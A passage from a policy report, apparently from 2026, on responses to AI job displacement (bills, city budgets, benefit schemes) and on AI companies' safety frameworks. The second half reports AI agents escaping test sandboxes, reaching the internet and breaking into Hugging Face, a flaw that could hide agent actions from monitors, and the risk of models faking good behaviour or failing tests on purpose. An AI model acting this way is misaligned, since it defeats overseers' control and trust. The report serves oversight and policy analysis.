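- Shifts change the role of paid work itself, through a shorter week or public ownership of AI wealth.

Congress has several kinds of bills before it. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes one that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October. It would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers, and provide 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5%. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes three others. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI use, digital advertising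 revenue (at 5%) and excess profits (at 50%), and put the proceeds into a fund that could retrain displaced workers. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues would tax AI companies by the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and raise the rate when unemployment rises. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI.

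Wyden's bill comes closest to a plan because it specifies a trigger and uses existing agencies. But of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030, only the extreme one would activate the trigger. Unemployment is 11.9% in that scenario and 4.6% in the substantial one. Even in the extreme scenario, the trigger could fail if wages fell fast enough to keep unemployment low.

None of these bills had become law by the autumn. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, relaying New York Times reporting, says that even the bipartisan bill on reporting layoffs had stalled, and that Republicans were largely following President Trump's hands-off approach. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced. Unemployment insurance reform was delayed long before AI became a reason for it, and Evermore points out that bipartisan commissions recommended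 similar changes in 1980 and 1996.

States have acted more, mostly by restricting AI in particular jobs. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Several states require a human to make certain sensitive decisions, such as whether an insurer pays for treatment. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers or denying those companies subsidies, and New Jersey legislators have proposed a right to retraining. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has set up a FutureWorks Commission to make recommendations.

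Unions could also limit employers' use of AI, as Hollywood screenwriters did with a strike in 2023, but fewer than 6% of American private-sector workers belong to one. Brookings found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

New York City has gone further than most governments in working out what displacement would do to its budget. In May 2026 its elected financial watchdog, Mark Levine, published New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026). Hoodline (2026), a local news site, gives the probabilities of its five scenarios:

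| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI-Empowered (the baseline) | 35% |
| AI Falls Flat | 25% |
| Job Replacement | 20% |
| Productivity Boon | 15% |
| AI Shockwave | 5% |

In the Shockwave scenario, the city has 259,000 fewer private-sector jobs than in the baseline by early 2029, and collects a total of about $14 billion less in taxes by mid-2030. Levine wants a rainy-day fund equal to 16% of tax revenue, with firmer rules on when the city may spend it. The city collects a little over $80 billion a year in taxes, so the fund would hold about $13 billion, nearly enough to cover the worst shortfall.

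The fund would be useful whether AI falls flat or replaces workers, so it is a good choice for a planner who doesn't know which will happen. The table gives a 25% chance that AI falls flat, and the Job Replacement and Shockwave scenarios together have the same chance. But Levine can only recommend the fund, because the mayor and the city council write the budget. The reserve would also only keep city services running, not replace anyone's wages.

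### What other governments have in place

In October 2026 China's State Council issued the broadest official document on the subject. EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) dates the guidance to 16 October, a week before its release. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) reports that it encourages companies that introduce AI on a large scale to set an "unemployment buffer period", during which they would warn affected workers and help them retrain or find other jobs. The guidance also calls for job losses to be assessed before some AI projects go ahead in industries that companies need official permission to enter. Authorities are to consider the scale and pace of AI adoption in industries that employ many people.

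The guidance assigns work to government departments and has the central government's authority. But it only encourages companies to set a buffer period, so they can decline. The assessments could have more force, because officials who control entry to an industry can refuse permission. Whether the assessments act as a brake will depend on how often officials refuse and on what grounds.

The other governments in the table mostly rely on measures that they adopted for job loss in general.

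| Government | Measure in force | What sets it off | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A fund that helps member states retrain and place displaced workers | Usually at least 200 job losses at one company or in one region | At most about €200 million a year |
| United Kingdom | Employers must consult staff and notify the government before mass redundancies | 20 or more planned redundancies at one workplace within 90 days | Gives workers time but little income |
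| Singapore | Up to S$6,000 over six months for jobseekers | Involuntary job loss | When it began in 2025, covered only people who had earned S$5,000 a month or less |
| Australia | JobSeeker, a flat payment with a means test | Being out of work with a low income | Doesn't rise with a person's former wage |

These measures have clear legal authority, but they are small or badly matched to the workers AI is likely to affect first. Singapore's earnings limit excludes many professionals. If two million Europeans lost their jobs in a year, the EU fund could spend about €100 on each. The EU acted on a larger scale during the pandemic, when it lent 19 member states €98 billion, mainly to support schemes that kept workers employed on shorter hours. That programme expired at the end of 2022, so reviving it would take a new decision.

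Britain also announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026 to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise ministers. A unit like this could provide the data needed to trigger a policy response, but it doesn't determine what that response would be.

In Australia, the most specific contingency planning comes from a think tank, the Grattan Institute, rather than the government. In *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, Wiltshire and Chang consider mass unemployment unlikely but want the government to plan for it. They call the JobSeeker payment "punitively low", and their options include unemployment insurance tied to former wages, earlier access to pension savings, and individual training accounts that government, employers and workers would pay into.

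Legal entitlements can shrink over time, as unemployment insurance has in Canada. It covered 87% of unemployed Canadians in 1976 and 38% in 2019, according to an article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. Since 1973, federal law has required employers to give notice and consult workers about technological change, but only in industries that employ about 6% of the workforce.

### What the instruments do and what they cost

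The costs below are for the United States. They come from simple arithmetic on assumed payments and only indicate the scale of spending.

| Instrument | Rough cost or yield | In a temporary shock | If demand for labour falls permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | $12 billion per million people, for 26 extra weeks at $450 | Suitable | Suitable only as a bridge |
| Wage insurance | $5 billion a year per million people, at $5,000 each | Suitable if other jobs exist | Poor |
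| Retraining | $10 billion per million people, at $10,000 each | Suitable where employers lack staff | Poor |
| Subsidised shorter hours | $3.6 billion a year per million workers, if hours fall by 10%, pay is $60,000 and the state replaces 60% of lost pay | Suitable | Expensive to keep up |
| Tax on AI use | Raises $20 billion a year, at 10% of $200 billion in sales | Raises little | One possible source of money |
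| Public wealth fund | Needs $6.7 trillion to pay each adult $1,000 a year | Too slow | Suitable if it starts early |
| Basic income | $3.2 trillion a year, at $1,000 a month for each adult | Mostly goes to people who still have jobs | Suitable if the tax base can support it |

Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits are the easiest to scale up, because agencies already know who the claimants are. The main worry is that they could reduce hiring. Rajan argues that overly generous benefits force employers to offer higher wages to attract unemployed people, which leads them to create fewer jobs. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) cites research finding that longer benefits did little to discourage job searches in the Great Recession and the pandemic, and helped families keep up essential spending.

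Both claims could be true. In a deep recession there are so few vacancies that someone who searches less hard mostly leaves a job for somebody else to take. If AI displaced office workers while hospitals and builders were still short of staff, the same benefits could leave vacancies unfilled. The American evidence also comes from benefit extensions that people knew would end.

Wage insurance avoids some of this problem because it pays people for taking a job. If a worker who earned $60,000 takes a job at $48,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays $6,000 a year. The version within trade adjustment assistance covered half the gap for workers over 50, but paid at most $10,000 over two years, so this worker's payments would have stopped after 20 months. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) reports an estimate that the scheme raised the probability of employment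 by 8% to 17%, and that it largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. But Anthropic acknowledges that studies of similar schemes in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

Retraining is politically popular, but its record is mixed. Short courses that lead to jobs with particular employers have raised incomes significantly, while the results of traditional government programmes vary. Places can also be scarce. Canada lets some people study full-time while receiving unemployment benefits, but it approved only 613 people in 2020–21, less than 1% of those eligible. Planners also have to know which jobs to train people for. Evermore would rather rebuild the Employment Service, a public agency created in 1933 that helps people find work that suits their existing skills.

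Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, is the best-known scheme for shorter hours. When orders fall, a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff, and the state replaces 60% of the lost pay, or somewhat more for parents. A worker whose hours fall by 10% loses about 4% of their income. Germany was the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis, which AI Frontiers partly credits to the scheme. Short-time work is most effective when orders return. If AI has permanently taken over the work, the subsidy keeps people in jobs the firm no longer needs.

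A permanently shorter working week is a different proposal, because it would share out whatever work remains. But someone would still have to make up the lost pay. Employers could do so if productivity rose enough, but they probably wouldn't without pressure from unions or the law if most of the gain went to the owners of capital.

Taxes on AI use are meant both to slow automation and to raise money, but a tax high enough to slow automation also reduces the AI use it taxes. A tax on tokens also applies equally to AI that helps a lawyer work faster and AI that replaces her. Casar's rate would rise with unemployment, which would slow automation at the right time if AI caused the job losses. In an ordinary recession, it would raise costs for firms that were already struggling.

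In *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) instead propose taxing investment income more like wages. They estimate that this would raise about $40 billion a year. That could pay for a good deal of wage insurance but would cover little of a severe shock. Fully compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would take transfers of 9% of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year in today's economy. The tax would raise more in that scenario because capital income would be much higher, but it would still cover only a small fraction of the transfers.

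A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and pays them some of the returns. Alaska has done this with oil money since 1982, and in most recent years has paid each resident between $1,000 and $2,000. Stakes in AI companies alone would produce much less at first. A 10% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $100 billion, and paying out 4% of that each year would give every American adult about $15. A fund could pay a substantial income only if AI made its holdings far more valuable, or if the fund also owned much of the rest of the economy.

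Basic income, by contrast, reaches everyone at once, including people who have never had a job or can't prove that AI displaced them, but it costs more than a tenth of GDP from the first year. That is hard to justify while most adults still earn wages. If labour's share of income fell towards zero in a much richer economy, the same payment would be a smaller share of output, and most people would need it.

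A government facing rising unemployment won't know at first whether the shock is temporary. It could start by extending unemployment benefits, which would suit either a temporary or a lasting shock for a year or two, and watch whether displaced workers find jobs. As payments continue for longer, Anthropic suggests gradually moving them from a share of each person's former wage towards the same minimum for everyone. After several years, the system would resemble a basic income for people without work.

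### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework, according to Brookings. The framework recommends different measures for three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles |
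| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state, aid for badly affected industries, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, more public jobs in fields such as care and teaching, and possibly new taxes, basic income or public wealth funds |

The framework also calls for some measures whatever happens: better data, a small government unit to watch for early signals, and faster computer systems for unemployment insurance. At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support rules and incentives to slow job displacement, as long as they applied to every firm.

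The framework has clearer triggers than most proposals and reports evidence against its own measures. It also warns that a policy suited to a temporary shock can do harm in a lasting one if it ties income more closely to employment. Yet at the highest level of unemployment, it recommends larger wage insurance, which pays only people who have found a job.

The framework's highest trigger is also vague, because "historical peaks" could mean the 14.8% American unemployment of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. Unemployment would not reach either figure in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which the Anthropic Institute itself published, even though all the extra output would go to the owners of capital. A second trigger based on labour's share of income would cover that case. The framework advises governments to watch the labour share but doesn't set a trigger level for it.

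Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" to fund income support at the highest level. This gap is important because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The headline of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, goes further than the framework. The company lists taxes on AI use among several options and says it is willing to pay its fair share, but names no rate.

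In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic commits $350 million of its own money, with $200 million for research and $150 million for a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers. The research money will fund studies of income support, help for workers changing jobs, and ways to give workers a stake in AI's growth, among other subjects. Good trials could improve much larger public programmes. As direct aid, $350 million would cover about 22,000 people at the average pandemic benefit.

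OpenAI has been less specific. According to Brookings, the company published a white paper that described a wealth fund that would give the public a stake in AI companies, but it did not endorse particular proposals.

Both companies would benefit from some of these ideas. The government's new investment accounts for children can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to be able to hold shares in AI companies too. That would create new buyers for the shares. It would also give millions of voters a reason to want AI companies to be profitable, which could make strict regulation less popular. And if taxpayers fund most of the support for displaced workers, the companies whose products displaced them would pay less of it.

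These interests don't make the proposals wrong. Third Way and Senate Democrats, who don't sell AI, also want longer benefits with automatic triggers. The companies' interests matter most in deciding who pays, and Kelly's bill, with its 5% and 50% rates, is far more definite about that than anything from Anthropic or OpenAI.

On 2 December, another industry-backed group published 19 recommendations on subjects such as labour data, education and support for workers. The group was a bipartisan task force run by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) says the task force wants governments, employers and others to design or adopt the recommendations within 12 to 24 months.

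### Whether to wait for clearer evidence

One argument for waiting is that the data show no mass displacement in the United States by mid-2026. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts think AI may change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment. Adoption can also be very slow. Rajan notes that automated telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s. Acting early could mean training people for the wrong occupations, taxing tools that make workers more productive, or discouraging hiring with benefits that prove unnecessary.

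Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* replies that uncertainty about the size of the problem is no excuse for failing to help workers now. This is convincing for measures that would be useful anyway, such as faster payment systems, which would help in any recession. An automatic trigger for benefits costs almost nothing until unemployment reaches the set level, so it avoids most of the harm that critics expect from generous benefits in a healthy job market.

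Small effects on employment during a period of growth are also weak evidence about the next recession. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession, when firms under pressure reorganise. If AI follows that pattern, job losses could stay low for years and then rise within months, too quickly for a government to pass a law and rebuild a payment system.

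The reply is weaker for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. A full basic income or a heavy tax on AI can wait for evidence of a lasting fall in the demand for labour, if someone has worked out the details beforehand. Investment accounts have to start early to be worth much, but even then small accounts would not replace income support, because a $1,000 deposit that earns 5% a year grows to only about $2,400 in 18 years.

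Waiting makes sense only if somebody is collecting evidence. The layoff reports under the Warner–Hawley bill would help a little, but employers may not know which layoffs AI caused, or may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The reports would also miss young people whom firms never hired. A government that wants to wait needs data on hiring, hours and pay by occupation, and a threshold, agreed in advance, at which it will stop waiting.

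## What AI companies plan to do about misaligned systems

People who lose their jobs can apply to an agency that has paid benefits for decades, but if an AI system works against its developer's intentions, the first people able to stop it are usually the developer's own staff. They mostly follow rules their company wrote. The most important of these rules make up the company's safety framework, which lists the safeguards required for each dangerous capability.

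### From test to decision

Suppose a company worries that a future model could break into well-protected computers without human help. It decides in advance what level of hacking ability counts as dangerous. Staff test the model during training and again before release. If the model reaches that level, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model. Executives then decide whether the safeguards are strong enough for the company to continue.

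METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared several companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability appears before its safeguards are ready, tests designed not to underestimate a model's capabilities, a timetable for testing, and oversight from inside and outside the company.

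Frameworks focus on capabilities partly because goals are harder to test. A model that can't break into a server can't fake doing so, but a misaligned model could fake good behaviour. It could also fail a capability test on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Reaching a capability threshold shows only how much harm a model could do, so staff need separate evidence about whether it is likely to try.

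### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Executives, with outside reviewers for some reports | An advisory group recommends, executives decide, a board committee oversees | Mostly internal decision-makers |
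| On what trigger? | Regular risk reports; any pause depends partly on competitors | A model reaches High or Critical capability | A model reaches a defined capability level |
| With what authority? | Its own policy, which it revised four times between February and July 2026 | Its own framework, which it began rewriting in August 2026 | Its own framework, now in its fourth version |
| With what resources? | About 150 product engineers moved to security and related work in 2026 | Monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing it covers | Whatever the company assigns |
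| Has anyone rehearsed it? | The 2025 version promised exercises, including one for a pause in training | Since the summer of 2026, AI agents have tried to break out of its test environments | Staff test the models regularly |

OpenAI has the clearest triggers. Its framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create new ways to cause severe harm, and OpenAI must halt the model's development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

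None of the three capabilities is misalignment itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, partly addresses this by treating loss of control as a separate risk with its own tiers and setting out how staff should detect, investigate and report serious incidents.

Google DeepMind handles misalignment together with AI that can do machine-learning research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, approves of the new version's stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But it calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

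### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, set a level of protection for each level of model capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next capability level. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was well below the next capability threshold or had the required safeguards.

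Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It replaced the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of planned work, and public Risk Reports. Version 3.4 keeps this structure, including an appendix on competitors.

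Anthropic's argument is strong if a pause by one company would hardly slow the others. But the old pledge gave employees and the public a fixed standard to hold the company to, whereas a Risk Report can describe a danger in detail without obliging anyone to stop.

Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has included an exception based on what competitors release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to announce that it was making the exception and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

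Exceptions like these can make every company's standards depend on the least careful company. If five companies decide independently and each has an 80% chance of holding back a certain kind of dangerous model, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, at least one releases it, and the others can then argue that their own restraint no longer achieves much.

### The Hugging Face incident

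In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, an article in the Russian magazine Профиль, says that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, and that some tasks were deliberately impossible. The AI agents found flaws in OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they reasoned that the answers might be there. They gained access to a limited set of data and several accounts.

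OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack.

Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out and began containing them.

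The incident was a case of misalignment, like the boat-racing system that drove in circles to collect points, but it is weak evidence that the agents sought power for its own sake. The most serious failure was that OpenAI didn't notice in time.

The attack began during testing, which safety frameworks rely on to discover danger. Testers may have to remove a model's normal safeguards to find out how much harm it can do, so the test environment has to contain the model at its most dangerous. Anthropic's models similarly took unauthorised actions while running without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case an outside evaluator had set up the test environment incorrectly, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

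### Written rules and improvised decisions

The companies slowed or stopped work several times in the following months. The last column gives the most likely basis for each decision, inferred from the companies' published reasons.

| When | Decision | Reason given | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and holds its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might be at the Critical level | Judgement, with some support from the framework |
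| Summer | Anthropic pauses some training and moves staff to security | Unauthorised actions by its models | Judgement |
| 1 September | OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for Astra | Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity | Framework |
| September | OpenAI stops training its strongest models for 11 days | A model in training reaches the internet | Judgement |
| September | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model needs more time to meet safety standards | Judgement, under new standards |
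| November | Anthropic delays its next large training run by at least six weeks | The company wants a higher standard of safety | Judgement |

Astra is the best example in support of written rules. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That met the Critical threshold, so Astra needed stronger safeguards.

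But OpenAI was still working out those safeguards as the model approached the threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that some Astra training and tests already met the new security standards, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused until engineers could upgrade their environments. On the same day, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described plans for a new framework.

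The teams responsible for a framework can change too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The companies learned from the incidents about problems their frameworks had not required them to prepare for. OpenAI now checks models' internal activity for signs of trouble as the models produce each piece of text, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. According to Help Net Security, staff must then pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) instead describes a pause that starts automatically if staff can't resolve an alert in time.

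OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding what to do. On Help Net Security's timetable, a dangerous agent could continue for about an hour after the monitors first flagged it. That is much shorter than the two days the attack lasted in July, but a system that can copy itself or steal passwords could do a lot of damage in an hour.

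Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios reports that each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their usual jobs. The reassignment therefore has a clear end point, unlike the open-ended pauses discussed earlier.

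### The autumn pauses

The incident on 20 September tested OpenAI's new controls. A model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and stopped training, testing and much of the internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

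This was the closest to a full rehearsal that any of the companies has described. It tested the defences against models that were trying to escape and found real weaknesses. It would have been more useful before the accident, though, like the surprise drill that might have saved the oil-spill plan in Alaska.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, also found weaknesses. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it uses in production, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

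OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, without a government order. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave it as an example of a model held back for more safety work. The decision was more about misalignment than capability, because the worry was that the model would do things nobody had allowed.

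The same document requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The advisory group "may" review those decisions, which is a weaker rule than requiring its recommendation every time.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that he still thought a general halt to AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers had to slow down. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would erase nearly half of that lead.

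The actual delay is probably shorter. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. If that pace holds, six weeks now bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did then.

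Anthropic's shares, which it had listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price can move for many reasons. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It has moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. But Amodei has published no measurable standard that the work must meet, so it will be hard for anyone else to judge whether training should restart.

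### Pacing by example

The delay follows from a larger argument in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

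Amodei calls the theory behind this a "Race to the Top". In this theory, a leading company that adopts a good practice attracts employees and customers, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. He says he asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. The theory's weakness is that competitors can announce a practice more easily than they can adopt it.

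OpenAI's response is an example of both effects. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the September commitment, and by 16 November the company had signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

- Apollo Research assesses whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
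- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

All four have access to at least some material that outsiders rarely get, such as unfinished models, training data or monitoring records. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

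In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He also sets out the terms for Apollo's team of six, which will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something that an employee said only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms protect against a cover-up but are less help in finding a problem that no document records and that employees mention only to one another.

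### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. Unlike a threshold, which defines when a company should act, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, because they have to explain why going ahead is acceptable.

On 28 September, the day of the report that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

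Apollo's assessment suggests what such an argument might contain. It will test four claims:

1. Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests don't provoke it into subversion.
3. It hasn't attempted subversion when employees use it.
4. If it reasoned about subversion, people would be able to detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, since a clean record means little if monitors can't see the bad behaviour.

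Tests provide limited evidence about rare failures, even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could be 1 in 1,000, so a model that does a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day. Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing a similar rate by testing alone would take about three billion clean tests. A deceptive model would behave differently in tests, so this calculation wouldn't apply to it.

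A convincing safety case therefore needs evidence about how a model works as well as how it behaves. OpenAI studies "monitorability", or how reliably people and programs can detect bad behaviour from a model's actions and written reasoning. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, reports that OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. The evidence that supports a safety case for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

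### Longer-term plans

Alignment research aims to give models the right goals, so that safety depends less on catching misbehaviour. In October, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the document is now organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI wants models to understand what people mean instead of following instructions literally. It admits that current models don't fully reflect the document, and is exploring new training methods.

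The Model Spec is more like a specification than a plan, because it describes the goal in some detail but developers still lack a reliable way to give a model that goal or to check whether the model has it. A misaligned model that knew the document perfectly could also use it to appear aligned.

Companies increasingly expect AI to do their safety work. OpenAI thinks its models will soon carry out most of its security work, including defence against other models. In its autumn exercise, agents found flaws that people had missed, which supports this expectation. However, such flaws are easy to verify, because the agent either escapes or doesn't. Alignment research more often produces an argument or a training method that people can't check so directly. A misaligned AI doing this research could produce a flawed result that looks convincing. Grossi identified the same weakness in using AI to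 supervise other AI.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more radical proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. They suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a defined level. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too capable for them to understand. Kulveit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about whole societies.

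A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI proposes basing it on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i before seeing it. A model that gave every correct token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4. Perfect prediction gives 1, so lower is better.

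Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, which makes it convenient for setting limits. But InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts two serious problems: companies' figures are hard to compare, and perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below the limit and still make its model much more dangerous. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed, but outsiders can't verify the figures. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce a limit.

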